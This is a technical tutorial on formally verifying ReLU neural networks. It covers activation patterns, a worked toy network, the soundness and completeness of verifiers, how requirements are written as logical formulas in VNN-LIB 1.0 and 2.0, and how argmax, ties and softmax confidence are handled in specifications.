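# Formal verification of ReLU networks: how requirements are specified, checked and proven

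## What a ReLU network computes and what verification asks

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given region, or to find an input in that region for which it fails. The requirement might be that an output of a network steering a vehicle never exceeds a limit, or that a network reading medical scans gives a slightly altered image the same label. Engineers have long proved such things about ordinary programs. A network's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, but Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that the network still carries out a precise sequence of instructions, so the same kind of proof is possible in principle.

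Verification deals with requirements that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, such as a bound on an output, a label that survives small changes to the input, a loan decision that does not depend on the applicant's gender, or a small network that gives the same labels as the large one it replaces. Many sensible requirements cannot be stated this way. For example, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

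*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that most verification methods assume a ReLU network. Such a network uses only weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. This simplicity makes exact proof feasible.

### Layers, pre-activations and activation patterns

A layer takes a vector x and returns f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b a vector of biases and f an activation function. The map from x to Ax + b is affine, meaning that each output entry is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the network computes the composition of their functions. In a ReLU network, every f is either ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each entry separately, or the identity, which mostly appears in the last layer. Convolutional layers, common in image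 classifiers, also fit this definition because a convolution is an affine map in which many weights are zero and groups of neurons share the rest.

Each row of A, together with its bias, belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's value z before ReLU is applied is its pre-activation. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z; if z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. At z = 0 the output is 0 under either label, so either can be used. The activation pattern of an input specifies whether each neuron is active or inactive.

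Fix a pattern, and the nonlinearity disappears. ReLU then amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with one hidden layer, the output becomes

A2 D (A1 x + b1) + b2 = (A2 D A1) x + (A2 D b1 + b2),

which is a single affine function of x. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, carry the same substitution through any number of layers. They also show which inputs have a given pattern. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are affine in x to begin with, so "this neuron is active" is a linear inequality on the input. Once the first layer's states are settled, the second layer's pre-activations are affine in x as well, and so on down the network. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a region with flat sides,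 and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, stress that this region is always convex.

Together, these regions cover the whole input space. The network is affine on each region, and because ReLU is continuous, neighbouring pieces agree on their shared border. The network therefore computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Conversely, every such function can be computed by some ReLU network. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers always suffice if their width is unlimited. A verification method for ReLU networks is therefore, in effect, a method for all continuous piecewise linear functions, and restricting it to networks with two hidden layers of any width would not narrow that class.

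### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(−x2)

The network has two outputs, one for each label. Score 1 is h1 + h2 − h3. Score 2 is always 1.25, because its output neuron has zero weights and a bias of 1.25. The network's prediction is the label with the higher score (the argmax rule).

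Score 1 equals max(x1, x2). The larger of two numbers is ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, but the hidden layer can't pass x2 directly to the output because ReLU would replace negative values with 0. Instead, h2 carries the positive part of x2, h3 carries the negative part with its sign flipped, and h2 − h3 equals x2. Bollig uses these three neurons as a first example. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) stacks networks that compute the maximum of two numbers to get the maximum of many.

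At the point (0.5, 0.5) the pre-activations are 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The hidden neurons output 0, 0.5 and 0, score 1 is 0.5, and label 2 wins by a margin of 0.75. Over the whole plane the network has these regions:

| Where | Active neurons | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ x2 | h1, h2 | (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 |
| x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ x2 | h2 | x2 |
| x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ x2 | h1, h3 | (x1 − x2) − (−x2) = x1 |
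| x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ x2 | h3 | −(−x2) = x2 |

There are four regions but only two affine pieces, x1 and x2, because h2 and h3 both have a kink along the line x2 = 0 and these kinks cancel in the difference h2 − h3. A network can therefore have more patterns than pieces. Stargalla and colleagues give the general test for such cancellation in networks with one hidden layer, which is to group the neurons whose kinks lie on the same line (or plane, in higher dimensions) and check whether their weights balance. The number of patterns also depends on how we classify a neuron at exactly zero. If it counts only as inactive, as in their definition, this network has two more patterns, both confined to the line x2 = 0.

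Now let the input vary. The region of interest is the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], which contains every point that one can reach from (0.5, 0.5) by changing each coordinate by at most 0.5. Two requirements apply on it:

- the output bound: score 1 is at most 1;
- the label requirement: the label stays 2, which here means that score 1 stays below 1.25.

Inside the box x2 is never negative, so h2 never switches off and h3 never switches on. Such neurons are called stable, and they need no separate cases. Only h1 can be either on or off, and it switches along the diagonal x1 = x2, which cuts the box into two triangles. Score 1 equals x1 on one triangle and x2 on the other. Neither coordinate exceeds 1, so both requirements hold. The label requirement holds with a margin of 0.25, but the output bound has no margin because score 1 reaches 1 at points such as (1, 0).

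That is already a complete proof, and in principle the same procedure of checking an affine function on each pattern works for any ReLU network. However, a network with N hidden neurons can have up to 2^N patterns. Hanin and Rolnick found that networks usually stay far below this maximum. They counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained on handwritten digits and found roughly N²/2, both at the start of training and later. For 60 neurons that would be about 1,800 regions, compared with 2^60 (around 10^18) conceivable patterns.

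This finding is much more encouraging for a controller with a handful of sensor readings than for an image classifier. The exponent in the estimate is the number of input dimensions, which is two for a slice, but verifying an image classifier may mean letting hundreds of pixels vary at once. For a single hidden layer with no more neurons than inputs, the typical count is the full 2^N.

### Why testing cannot settle either requirement

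*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional way to validate a network as evaluating it on a large collection of inputs and checking whether the outputs are as desired. Suppose a tester runs the example network on all 121 points of the box whose coordinates are multiples of 0.1, and every test passes.

Now add three more hidden neurons and change score 1 by the amount

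100 · [ReLU(x1 − 0.52) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 0.55) + ReLU(x1 − 0.58)].

This term is zero up to x1 = 0.52, rises to 3 at 0.55, falls back to zero at 0.58 and stays there. The altered network gives the same scores as the original at all 121 test points, but at (0.55, 0) its score 1 is 3.55, which breaks both requirements. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps that a narrow enough spike can fit into, so a network that violates the requirements can give the same test results as one that meets them.

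Tests at a finite set of points can prove a property if we know how the network behaves between them. Score 1 is affine on each of the two triangles, so its largest value over a triangle is at a corner, and evaluating the four corners of the box would be enough. But we learn that score 1 is affine there from the weights and activation patterns, and running the network can't establish it, however many points we test. Testing every point that a computer can represent is impractical even for this toy box. A coordinate between 0 and 1 has about a billion possible values as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the box contains some 10^18 such points. At a billion evaluations per second, testing them all would take about 36 years.

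Adversarial attacks follow the gradient of the scores towards a wrong label. They do much better than random sampling, but they can still miss inputs that break the requirement. To create such cases, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks for *SoundnessBench*, some with ReLU and some with other activation functions. The training had two conflicting goals. Chosen points inside the permitted region should get a wrong label by a small margin, and every perturbation that an attack produced during training should get the right one. They then discarded each case in which a stronger attack still found the planted point, which left 206 inputs that break the requirement and that the attacks had missed. Because these networks were deliberately trained to hide failures, the result doesn't show how common such points are in ordinary networks. It does show that even a good search can fail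 to find a violation when one exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that the requirement holds.

### Proven, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and a requirement, and returns one of three answers. "Proven" means the requirement holds for every input in the region. "Violated" means it fails for at least one input, which the verifier normally returns as a counterexample. "Unknown" means the verifier could not establish either result.

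An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a "proven" answer has no check that simple. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of neural network verifiers, therefore requires a tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample when another tool disagrees, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool gains by guessing only if it is right more than fifteen times in sixteen.

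A verifier is sound if it never reports a requirement as proven when the requirement is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "proven" or "violated", and answers "violated" only when the requirement is false. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues rule out "unknown" altogether, whereas *No Soundness in the Real World* requires only that the verifier recognise every true property, which would allow "unknown" on false ones.

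Each property is trivial to get without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proven" is complete under either definition. In practice designers give up completeness for speed and try to keep soundness, because a false "proven" defeats the purpose of the exercise. (Whether the code lives up to the sound method on paper is another matter.)

The example network shows why a verifier may have to answer "unknown". A fast verifier might bound each hidden neuron separately. On the box, h1 is at most 1, h2 is at most 1 and h3 is never negative, so score 1 is at most 2. This bound is correct but proves neither requirement, since 2 exceeds both 1 and 1.25. It is loose because h1 reaches 1 only where x2 = 0, and h2 is 0 there. If the verifier treated 2 as a real output, it would report a violation that does not exist, which *Efficient Neural Network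 Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls a false alarm. A tighter bound of 1.2 would prove the label requirement but not the output bound, which requires the exact maximum.

Completeness also assumes unlimited time. In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. If a benchmark has a hundred problems with equal limits, each gets at most 3.6 minutes. A complete verifier that runs out of time scores the same as an incomplete one that stops without an answer.

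## Writing requirements as logical formulas

Nearly all the requirements that verifiers handle have the same form:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(N(x)).

N is the network. The input condition P picks out the region that matters, and the output condition Q is what must hold of the network's output there. With s1 standing for score 1, the output bound of the running example is

for all x1, x2: if 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, then s1 ≤ 1.

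### Turning a requirement into a query

Verifiers usually negate this formula and search for an input that makes the negation true. The negation of "if P, then Q" is "P and not Q", so the input condition stays as it was and only the output condition flips:

are there x1, x2 with 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and s1 > 1?

Any pair that satisfies this counterexample query violates the bound. Here no pair does, so the query is unsatisfiable and the bound is proven.

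Negating a requirement changes ≤ to >. If the query uses s1 ≥ 1 instead of s1 > 1, the point (1, 0) satisfies it, and the verifier reports a violation of a requirement that holds. Some tools accept only non-strict inequalities. Agate, which was new to the 2026 competition, could not yet read strict ones when its developer submitted it, according to Ladner and colleagues. The difference rarely matters for a trained network, because the maximum will hardly ever equal the limit exactly. A contradictory input condition is a more serious error. If someone swaps the ends of an interval and writes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 0, no input qualifies, so the query is unsatisfiable and every requirement is "proven" for every network.

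Negation also exchanges "and" with "or". Suppose score 1 must stay between 0 and 1, which means s1 ≥ 0 and s1 ≤ 1. An input breaks this requirement if s1 < 0 or s1 > 1. A verifier can search for each case separately. Finding an input in either case refutes the requirement, and proving it requires showing that neither case can occur. If a classifier with 100 labels must keep the expected label, the negation has 99 alternatives, one for each label that could overtake it.

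An "or" in the requirement becomes an "and" in the query. In a benchmark built on the object detector YOLO, the network passes if at least one of its bounding boxes still finds the right object with enough confidence. A counterexample must therefore make every box fail, and each box can fail in more than one way, for example by having too little confidence or finding the wrong object.

### Requirements on a single run

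The simplest requirements are bounds on the output, l ≤ N(x) ≤ u for every input x in a region. They can be used to specify a learned index, a network that predicts the position of a key in a database. The specification pairs intervals of keys with intervals of positions. For every key in an input interval, the predicted position must lie in the matching output interval, which limits the prediction error.

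Safety rules specify which actions are acceptable in a given situation. The best-known set concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Ladner and colleagues describe each network as having five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the class with the highest.

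Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in their 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input condition is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- bearing between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly head-on;
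- own speed of at least 980 feet per second;
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. At these speeds the aircraft would close the gap in under a second, so advising no turn would plainly be wrong. Written out, the condition is an "or": at least one of the four turns must score lower than "clear of conflict". The query is the input condition together with four inequalities,

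c ≤ t1 and c ≤ t2 and c ≤ t3 and c ≤ t4,

where c is the score of "clear of conflict" and t1 to t4 are the scores of the turns. The property leaves open which turn is right. A network that always advised a strong left would satisfy it.

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 problems.

### Requirements that compare two runs

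Some requirements concern how the output changes when the input does, so their formulas mention two inputs, x and x'.

Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output:

for all x, x' in the region: if x_i ≤ x'_i and all other entries agree, then N(x) ≤ N(x').

Networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return should have this property, because a wider query cannot match fewer rows. Collins Aerospace proposed a similar check, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point, for networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft component has left. Score 1 of the running example is monotone in both inputs, because the larger of two numbers cannot fall when one of them rises.

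In Bollig's version of fairness, features such as gender are sensitive and the rest are not:

for all x, x' in the region: if x and x' agree on every feature that is not sensitive, then N gives both the same label.

A counterexample is a pair of applicants who differ only in sensitive features and get different decisions. Suppose x2 is the sensitive feature in the running example. The network is fair on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] because every point there gets label 2. It is unfair on the larger box [0, 2] × [0, 2] because (0, 0) gets label 2 but (0, 2) gets label 1, since score 1 is 2 and score 2 is 1.25 at that point. The formula keeps all other features fixed, so a network that uses occupation as a proxy for gender can satisfy it and still treat men and women differently.

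Equivalence involves one input and two networks:

for all x in the region: N1(x) and N2(x) have the same label.

Besides replacing a large network with a small one, engineers might use equivalence to check a network against its retrained version, or against a copy that uses lower-precision numbers to save computation. They don't have to specify the right outputs, because the old network's outputs serve as the reference. The altered network with the narrow spike would fail this check against the original, although it passed every test. The check can't reveal faults in the old network, since an equivalent network has the same ones.

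Permutation invariance, another of Bollig's examples, requires the output to stay the same when the inputs are reordered. It makes sense for a network that predicts a group's votes from its members' ages. For ten people, the formula lists all 3,628,800 orderings. But if every reordering of an allowed input is also allowed, checking the nine swaps of neighbouring entries is enough, because any reordering is a series of such swaps.

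A verifier built for one network and one input can handle all of these once the two runs become one. The trick is to place two copies of the network side by side. The combined network takes x and x' together, and each of its weight matrices has A in two blocks with zeros elsewhere:

[ A 0 ]
[ 0 A ]

The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other, so the combined network outputs N(x) and N(x'). A last layer can subtract one from the other. For monotonicity of the running example in x1, that layer computes

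d = s1(x1', x2) − s1(x1, x2),

and the requirement is now the output bound d ≥ 0 on the region 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x1' ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Both copies read the same x2, so the combined network has three inputs instead of four. For equivalence the blocks hold the weights of two different networks, and both copies read the same x. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers can pass its values along unchanged, as h2 and h3 do with x2 in the running example.

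Using two copies of the network doubles the number of hidden neurons, which squares the number of conceivable activation patterns, from 8 to 64 in this example. The bounds are also looser if the verifier treats the copies separately. On the box, each copy's score 1 ranges from 0 to 1, so separate bounds show only that d lies between −1 and 1. To prove d ≥ 0, the verifier has to use the fact that the two copies receive nearly the same input.

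Doubling does not help with requirements in which a "there is" follows the "for all", such as "for all output values, there is an input that produces that value".

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers need these formulas in a file. The standard format is VNN-LIB, and the network itself sits in a separate file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the usual format for trained networks. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB took its notation from SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers, which puts each operator before its arguments. The assertions for the output bound of the running example are:

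```
; the input box
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; the violation to look for
(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

Names that begin with X stand for inputs, and names that begin with Y stand for outputs. Numbering starts at 0, so X_0 is x1 and Y_0 is score 1. All the assertions must hold together. The file describes a counterexample to the requirement, so the last line specifies a score above 1. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the requirement holds, while "sat" means that the network violates it. If the author forgets to negate the output condition, the file is still valid but checks the wrong thing.

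The competition restricts the format further by requiring both the input and the output part to be a disjunction of conjunctions, which is a list of alternatives, each a set of constraints that must all hold. Any combination of "and" and "or" can be rewritten in this form, but the result can be far longer. If a counterexample has to make ten bounding boxes fail and each can fail in two ways, the list has 2^10 = 1,024 alternatives.

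Sources disagree on how much arithmetic version 1.0 allowed inside a constraint. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each team wrote its own parser, so the two accounts may reflect what different tools accepted. Benchmark authors could safely compare a variable with a constant or with another variable. For anything more complex, they tended to build the arithmetic into the network.

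LinearizeNN, one of the competition's benchmarks, shows how. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak had approximated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by a set of linear models, each valid in its own region. They wanted to prove that the network stays close to them:

A x + b + l ≤ N(x) ≤ A x + b + u,

where l and u are the permitted errors. The limits on the output depend on the input here, and the authors could not express that within the format. So they added a skip connection, which carries the input past the other layers to the output, and one more linear layer to form each model's equation, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Once a layer can compute d = N(x) − (A x + b), the requirement is just l ≤ d ≤ u, with constants on both sides. The same device would turn "score 1 is at least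 x1" in the running example into a bound on s1 − x1.

The ml4acopf benchmark has nonlinear constraints. Its networks predict how to run a power grid at the lowest cost, and the predictions must obey physical laws and equipment limits. For example, power must balance at each node, and no line may carry too much. These constraints contain sines, cosines and squares, and VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The benchmark, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore adds a second part to the network that computes how much a prediction violates each constraint, so the specification only has to bound the violations. The predicting part uses only matrix multiplication and ReLU, but the combined network is not a ReLU network, so a verifier that supports only ReLU networks cannot handle it.

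Roy and colleagues also object to merging several networks into one file before verification. The verifier then checks a different file from the ones that will be deployed, and a solver given only the merged network cannot reuse what it derives about one copy of a network when it analyzes the other copy.

### What version 2.0 changed

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised the formats for allowing only one network per specification and noted that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what a network file computes. Matthew Daggitt (2025) asked for comments on a new version of VNN-LIB in July 2025 and announced its release on 14 December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*.

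A file now declares its networks before it constrains them. Apart from the opening line with the version number, the monotonicity query for the running example could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))

(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
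(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line declares that f and g are the same network file, so the solver can transfer bounds from one to the other and users don't have to build a doubled network by hand. The keyword "isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A network may also have several inputs and outputs, and a specification can constrain values in its hidden layers.

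Each declaration gives a number type. A type such as "float32" means the requirement applies to the network as the computer runs it, with rounding. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, and whoever uses it accepts that the proof may not hold for the rounded version. Version 1.0 had no way to state which of the two was meant.

Because ONNX lacks a semantics, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB against an abstract interface, which they call a network theory. It lists what a network format must supply, including its number types and the function each network file computes. A new release of ONNX needs a new description of that interface but no new version of VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to rule out internal contradictions.

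The new grammar would make the skip connections of LinearizeNN unnecessary, because a single constraint can include both inputs and outputs. The network in ml4acopf would still have to contain the sines and cosines, because the grammar's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication.

Uptake of version 2.0 has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0. Four others exist only in version 2.0, including one named for monotonicity and one named for isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that most tools could handle version 2.0 and used the 1.0 files when they met a construct they did not support.

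### Requirements that have no formula

People would most like to prove that an image classifier answers "dog" whenever the picture shows a dog, but no file format can express this requirement. The output condition, that "dog" must have the highest score, is easy to write, but the input condition would need a formal definition of a dog picture, which nobody has.

Bollig's answer is to prove other useful properties. For robustness, a person labels one photograph as a dog, and the formula then covers all images that differ from it only slightly. Fairness and equivalence do not require a definition of a dog. This answer is reasonable but limited, because a network that classifies every input as a dog is perfectly robust and fair. These proofs are therefore only meaningful for a network that also does well on ordinary test data. The small regions around labelled photographs also exclude nearly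 all the pictures of dogs that the network will ever receive.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the region. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier receives the two networks joined together and must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The requirement that the image show a vehicle at a given distance thus becomes a condition on five numbers, instead of on the more than one thousand pixel values in a 32 by 32 image. In a benchmark on handwritten digits, a generative model similarly produces slanted versions of a digit, and the classifier must label all of them correctly.

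The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce, and if the generator puts the vehicle at the wrong distance, the formula specifies the wrong answer. In the cGAN benchmark, the two networks also come from the same training process, so they might be consistent with each other but both wrong about real roads.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark builds its regions from example sentences. The classifier decides, for instance, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The benchmark takes a sentence, produces variants with the same meaning, turns each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box around these vectors. The classifier must give every point in the box the right label. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, so a violation may be one that no user could trigger. A rewording that was not among the variants may also fall outside the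 box, where the proof does not apply.

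## Label invariance: argmax, softmax and ties

A classifier with n labels outputs n scores s_1, …, s_n, and a separate rule picks the label. Linear arithmetic can compare the scores but has no operation that returns the position of the largest one, so a formula about labels has to spell the rule out. Bollig defines argmax as a set, because several scores can share the maximum:

argmax(s) = { i : s_i ≥ s_j for every j }.

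A program has to return a single label, so it also needs a tie rule. Bollig takes the smallest index in the set. Under this rule the network assigns label k exactly when

s_k > s_j for every j < k, and s_k ≥ s_j for every j > k.

In the running example, score 1 is max(x1, x2) and score 2 is 1.25, so the two tie at points such as (1.25, 0). There, argmax is {1, 2} and Bollig's rule gives label 1, while a rule that takes the largest index gives label 2. Ties usually occur only along thin boundaries, as they do here, but they can fill a whole region. For instance, wherever every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive, each score equals its output bias, so two labels with the same bias tie.

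### One margin per rival label

Suppose the network should give label k everywhere in a region. Its margin over a rival label j is s_k − s_j, and the requirement is

for all x in the region: s_k − s_j > 0 for every j ≠ k.

If label k's score minus each rival label's score (the margin) is positive, argmax contains only k, and every tie rule gives the same answer. The negation is that at least one margin is zero or negative, which can be checked with one query per rival label.

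Each margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so a verifier can treat it as one more output of the network. In the running example the expected label is 2 and the only rival is 1, so there is one margin,

1.25 − h1 − h2 + h3,

and one query: is there a point in the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] at which this margin is at most 0? There is none, since the smallest margin there is 0.25.

On the larger box [0, 1.25] × [0, 1.25], the point (1.25, 0) satisfies the query with a margin of exactly 0. The label changes there under Bollig's rule but stays 2 under the largest-index rule. A check that requires positive margins can therefore reject a network whose tie rule keeps the label, but it never accepts one whose label changes.

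### When neither input is fixed

Invariance around a given input is short to write because anyone can run the network on that input and read off its label. Fairness and equivalence fix no input in advance, so no label k is available to put into the formula. Bollig writes the condition as argmax(s) = argmax(s') and expands it into a disjunction over every set K of labels:

for some K: argmax(s) = K and argmax(s') = K.

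With 10 labels there are 1,024 sets to list, and with 100 labels about 10^30. But two sets are equal exactly when each element belongs to both or to neither, so this formula has the same meaning:

for every i: (s_i ≥ s_j for every j) if and only if (s'_i ≥ s'_j for every j).

The formula has n conditions with 2(n − 1) comparisons each, or 180 comparisons for 10 labels and 19,800 for 100. Introducing variables M and M' for the two maxima makes it shorter still. It then needs only the condition that s_i = M if and only if s'_i = M', for each i, so its length grows in proportion to n.

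A short formula can still be hard to check. With 10 labels, the two runs can disagree in 90 ways, compared with 9 when the expected label is known. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) ran one query per label i to check whether i can win the first run and lose the second. Their solver, Marabou, has no "not equal" constraint, so they split the condition M' − s'_i ≠ 0 into "less than 0" and "greater than 0". No input can satisfy the "less than" half, since M' is the maximum score.

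Comparing argmax sets is stricter than comparing the labels chosen by the smallest-index rule. Scores of (2, 2) and (2, 1) have different argmax sets, but the rule gives label 1 for both. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) formulates the equivalence of two networks as a one-way condition that any label that is maximal in the first must also be maximal in the second. This condition can hold even when the smallest-index rule gives different labels. If the first network's scores are (1, 2) and the second's are (1, 1), label 2 is maximal in both, but the rule gives label 2 for the first network and label 1 for the second.

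### Dropping softmax

Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

All n probabilities have the same denominator, and the exponential function is strictly increasing, so p_i ≥ p_j exactly when s_i ≥ s_j. Argmax is therefore the same set before and after softmax, including any ties. A requirement about the label can be written in terms of the scores, without softmax. This makes verification easier, because softmax is not piecewise linear, and nobody knows whether first-order logic over the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable.

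The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding can create a tie when, for example, labels 1 and 2 have scores 0 and 10^−8 and a program computes softmax with 32-bit numbers. Such programs usually subtract the largest score first, leaving −10^−8 and 0. The exponential of −10^−8 is about 0.99999999. The closest 32-bit numbers are 1 and roughly 0.99999994, so the result rounds to 1 and both probabilities are 0.5. A program that picks the label from the scores returns label 2, while one that picks it from the probabilities and breaks ties by the smallest index returns label 1. With 16-bit numbers, even a gap of 0.0002 between the scores is lost to rounding.

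Correct rounding can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order, so the only risk to the label is a tie. For 32-bit softmax, requiring every margin to be at least 0.001, instead of just positive, prevents ties with the winning label. Rounding inside the network is a separate problem because it changes the scores themselves. Ties are more common among the losing labels. If the winning score is 0, scores of −200 and −300 both get probability 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. This doesn't affect the label, but a requirement about which label comes second should refer to the scores.

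### Requirements on confidence

Confidence is the highest of the softmax probabilities, so a requirement such as "label k has a probability of at least t" can't simply drop softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_k) shows that only the margins matter. With m_j = s_k − s_j,

p_k = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−m_j) over all j ≠ k).

With two labels the sum has a single term, and the condition p ≥ t becomes

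e^(−m) ≤ (1 − t)/t, which is the same as m ≥ ln(t/(1 − t)).

The right-hand side is a constant, so this is again a linear condition on the scores, and it is equivalent to the confidence requirement. In the running example the smallest margin on the box is 0.25, so the probability of label 2 never falls below 1/(1 + e^(−0.25)), about 0.562. A required confidence of 0.55 corresponds to a margin of 0.201 and holds on the whole box, while one of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of 0.405 and fails at (1, 0).

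With n labels the exact condition is

the sum of e^(−m_j) over all j ≠ k is at most (1 − t)/t,

which is no longer linear. One linear condition that guarantees it comes from sharing the allowance equally. If each of the n − 1 terms is at most (1 − t)/((n − 1)t), the sum stays within its limit, so it is enough that every margin satisfies

m_j ≥ ln((n − 1)t/(1 − t)).

For 10 labels and t = 0.9, the required margin is ln 81, about 4.39. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one rival trails by 3 and the other eight trail by 10. The probability is then about 0.952, but the proof fails because the smallest margin is below 4.39. In the worst case, with one close rival and the rest far behind, this version rejects outputs with a confidence of nearly 0.988.

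Teuber and colleagues use a linear condition that errs the other way. No single term can exceed the limit for the whole sum, so p_k ≥ t implies

m_j ≥ ln(t/(1 − t)) for every j ≠ k.

For t = 0.9 this is ln 9, about 2.20, however many labels there are. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. With 10 labels, if all nine rivals trail by exactly ln 9, their terms sum to 1 and the top label's probability is only 0.5. Teuber and colleagues prove that the lowest confidence that passes with n labels is t/(t(2 − n) + n − 1). The gap between t and this value is zero for two labels and shrinks as t approaches 1. For 10 labels it is 0.4 at t = 0.9 and about 0.07 at t = 0.99.

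The version a verifier may use depends on where the confidence appears in the requirement. If the network must be confident, the verifier needs the sufficient version, because the necessary version would accept networks that aren't. If the requirement has the form "where the network is confident, its label must not change", the verifier needs the necessary version. It then checks every input on which the network is confident, but also some on which its confidence is below t, which can produce false alarms.

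Athavale and colleagues (2024) used a longer method. They first bounded the rivals' contribution using the largest rival score, in effect assuming that between one and n − 1 rivals have that score. (Their printed lower bound has a plus sign before the log(n − 1) term where the derivation gives a minus.) They then replaced the remaining curve with 35 straight segments. Teuber and colleagues proved that the error of this method is always larger than the worst error of their own single set of inequalities over all thresholds.

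### Bounding softmax directly

Other methods bound softmax with curves. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from intervals for the score differences, meaning each other label's score minus label k's. Since p_k falls as any of these differences grows, it is smallest when they are all at the top of their intervals and largest when they are all at the bottom. These two values are constant bounds on p_k. The researchers also derive curved bounds that vary with the scores and prove them tighter than the linear bounds in earlier work. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds concave, so a convex optimiser can combine them with linear constraints on the rest of the network.

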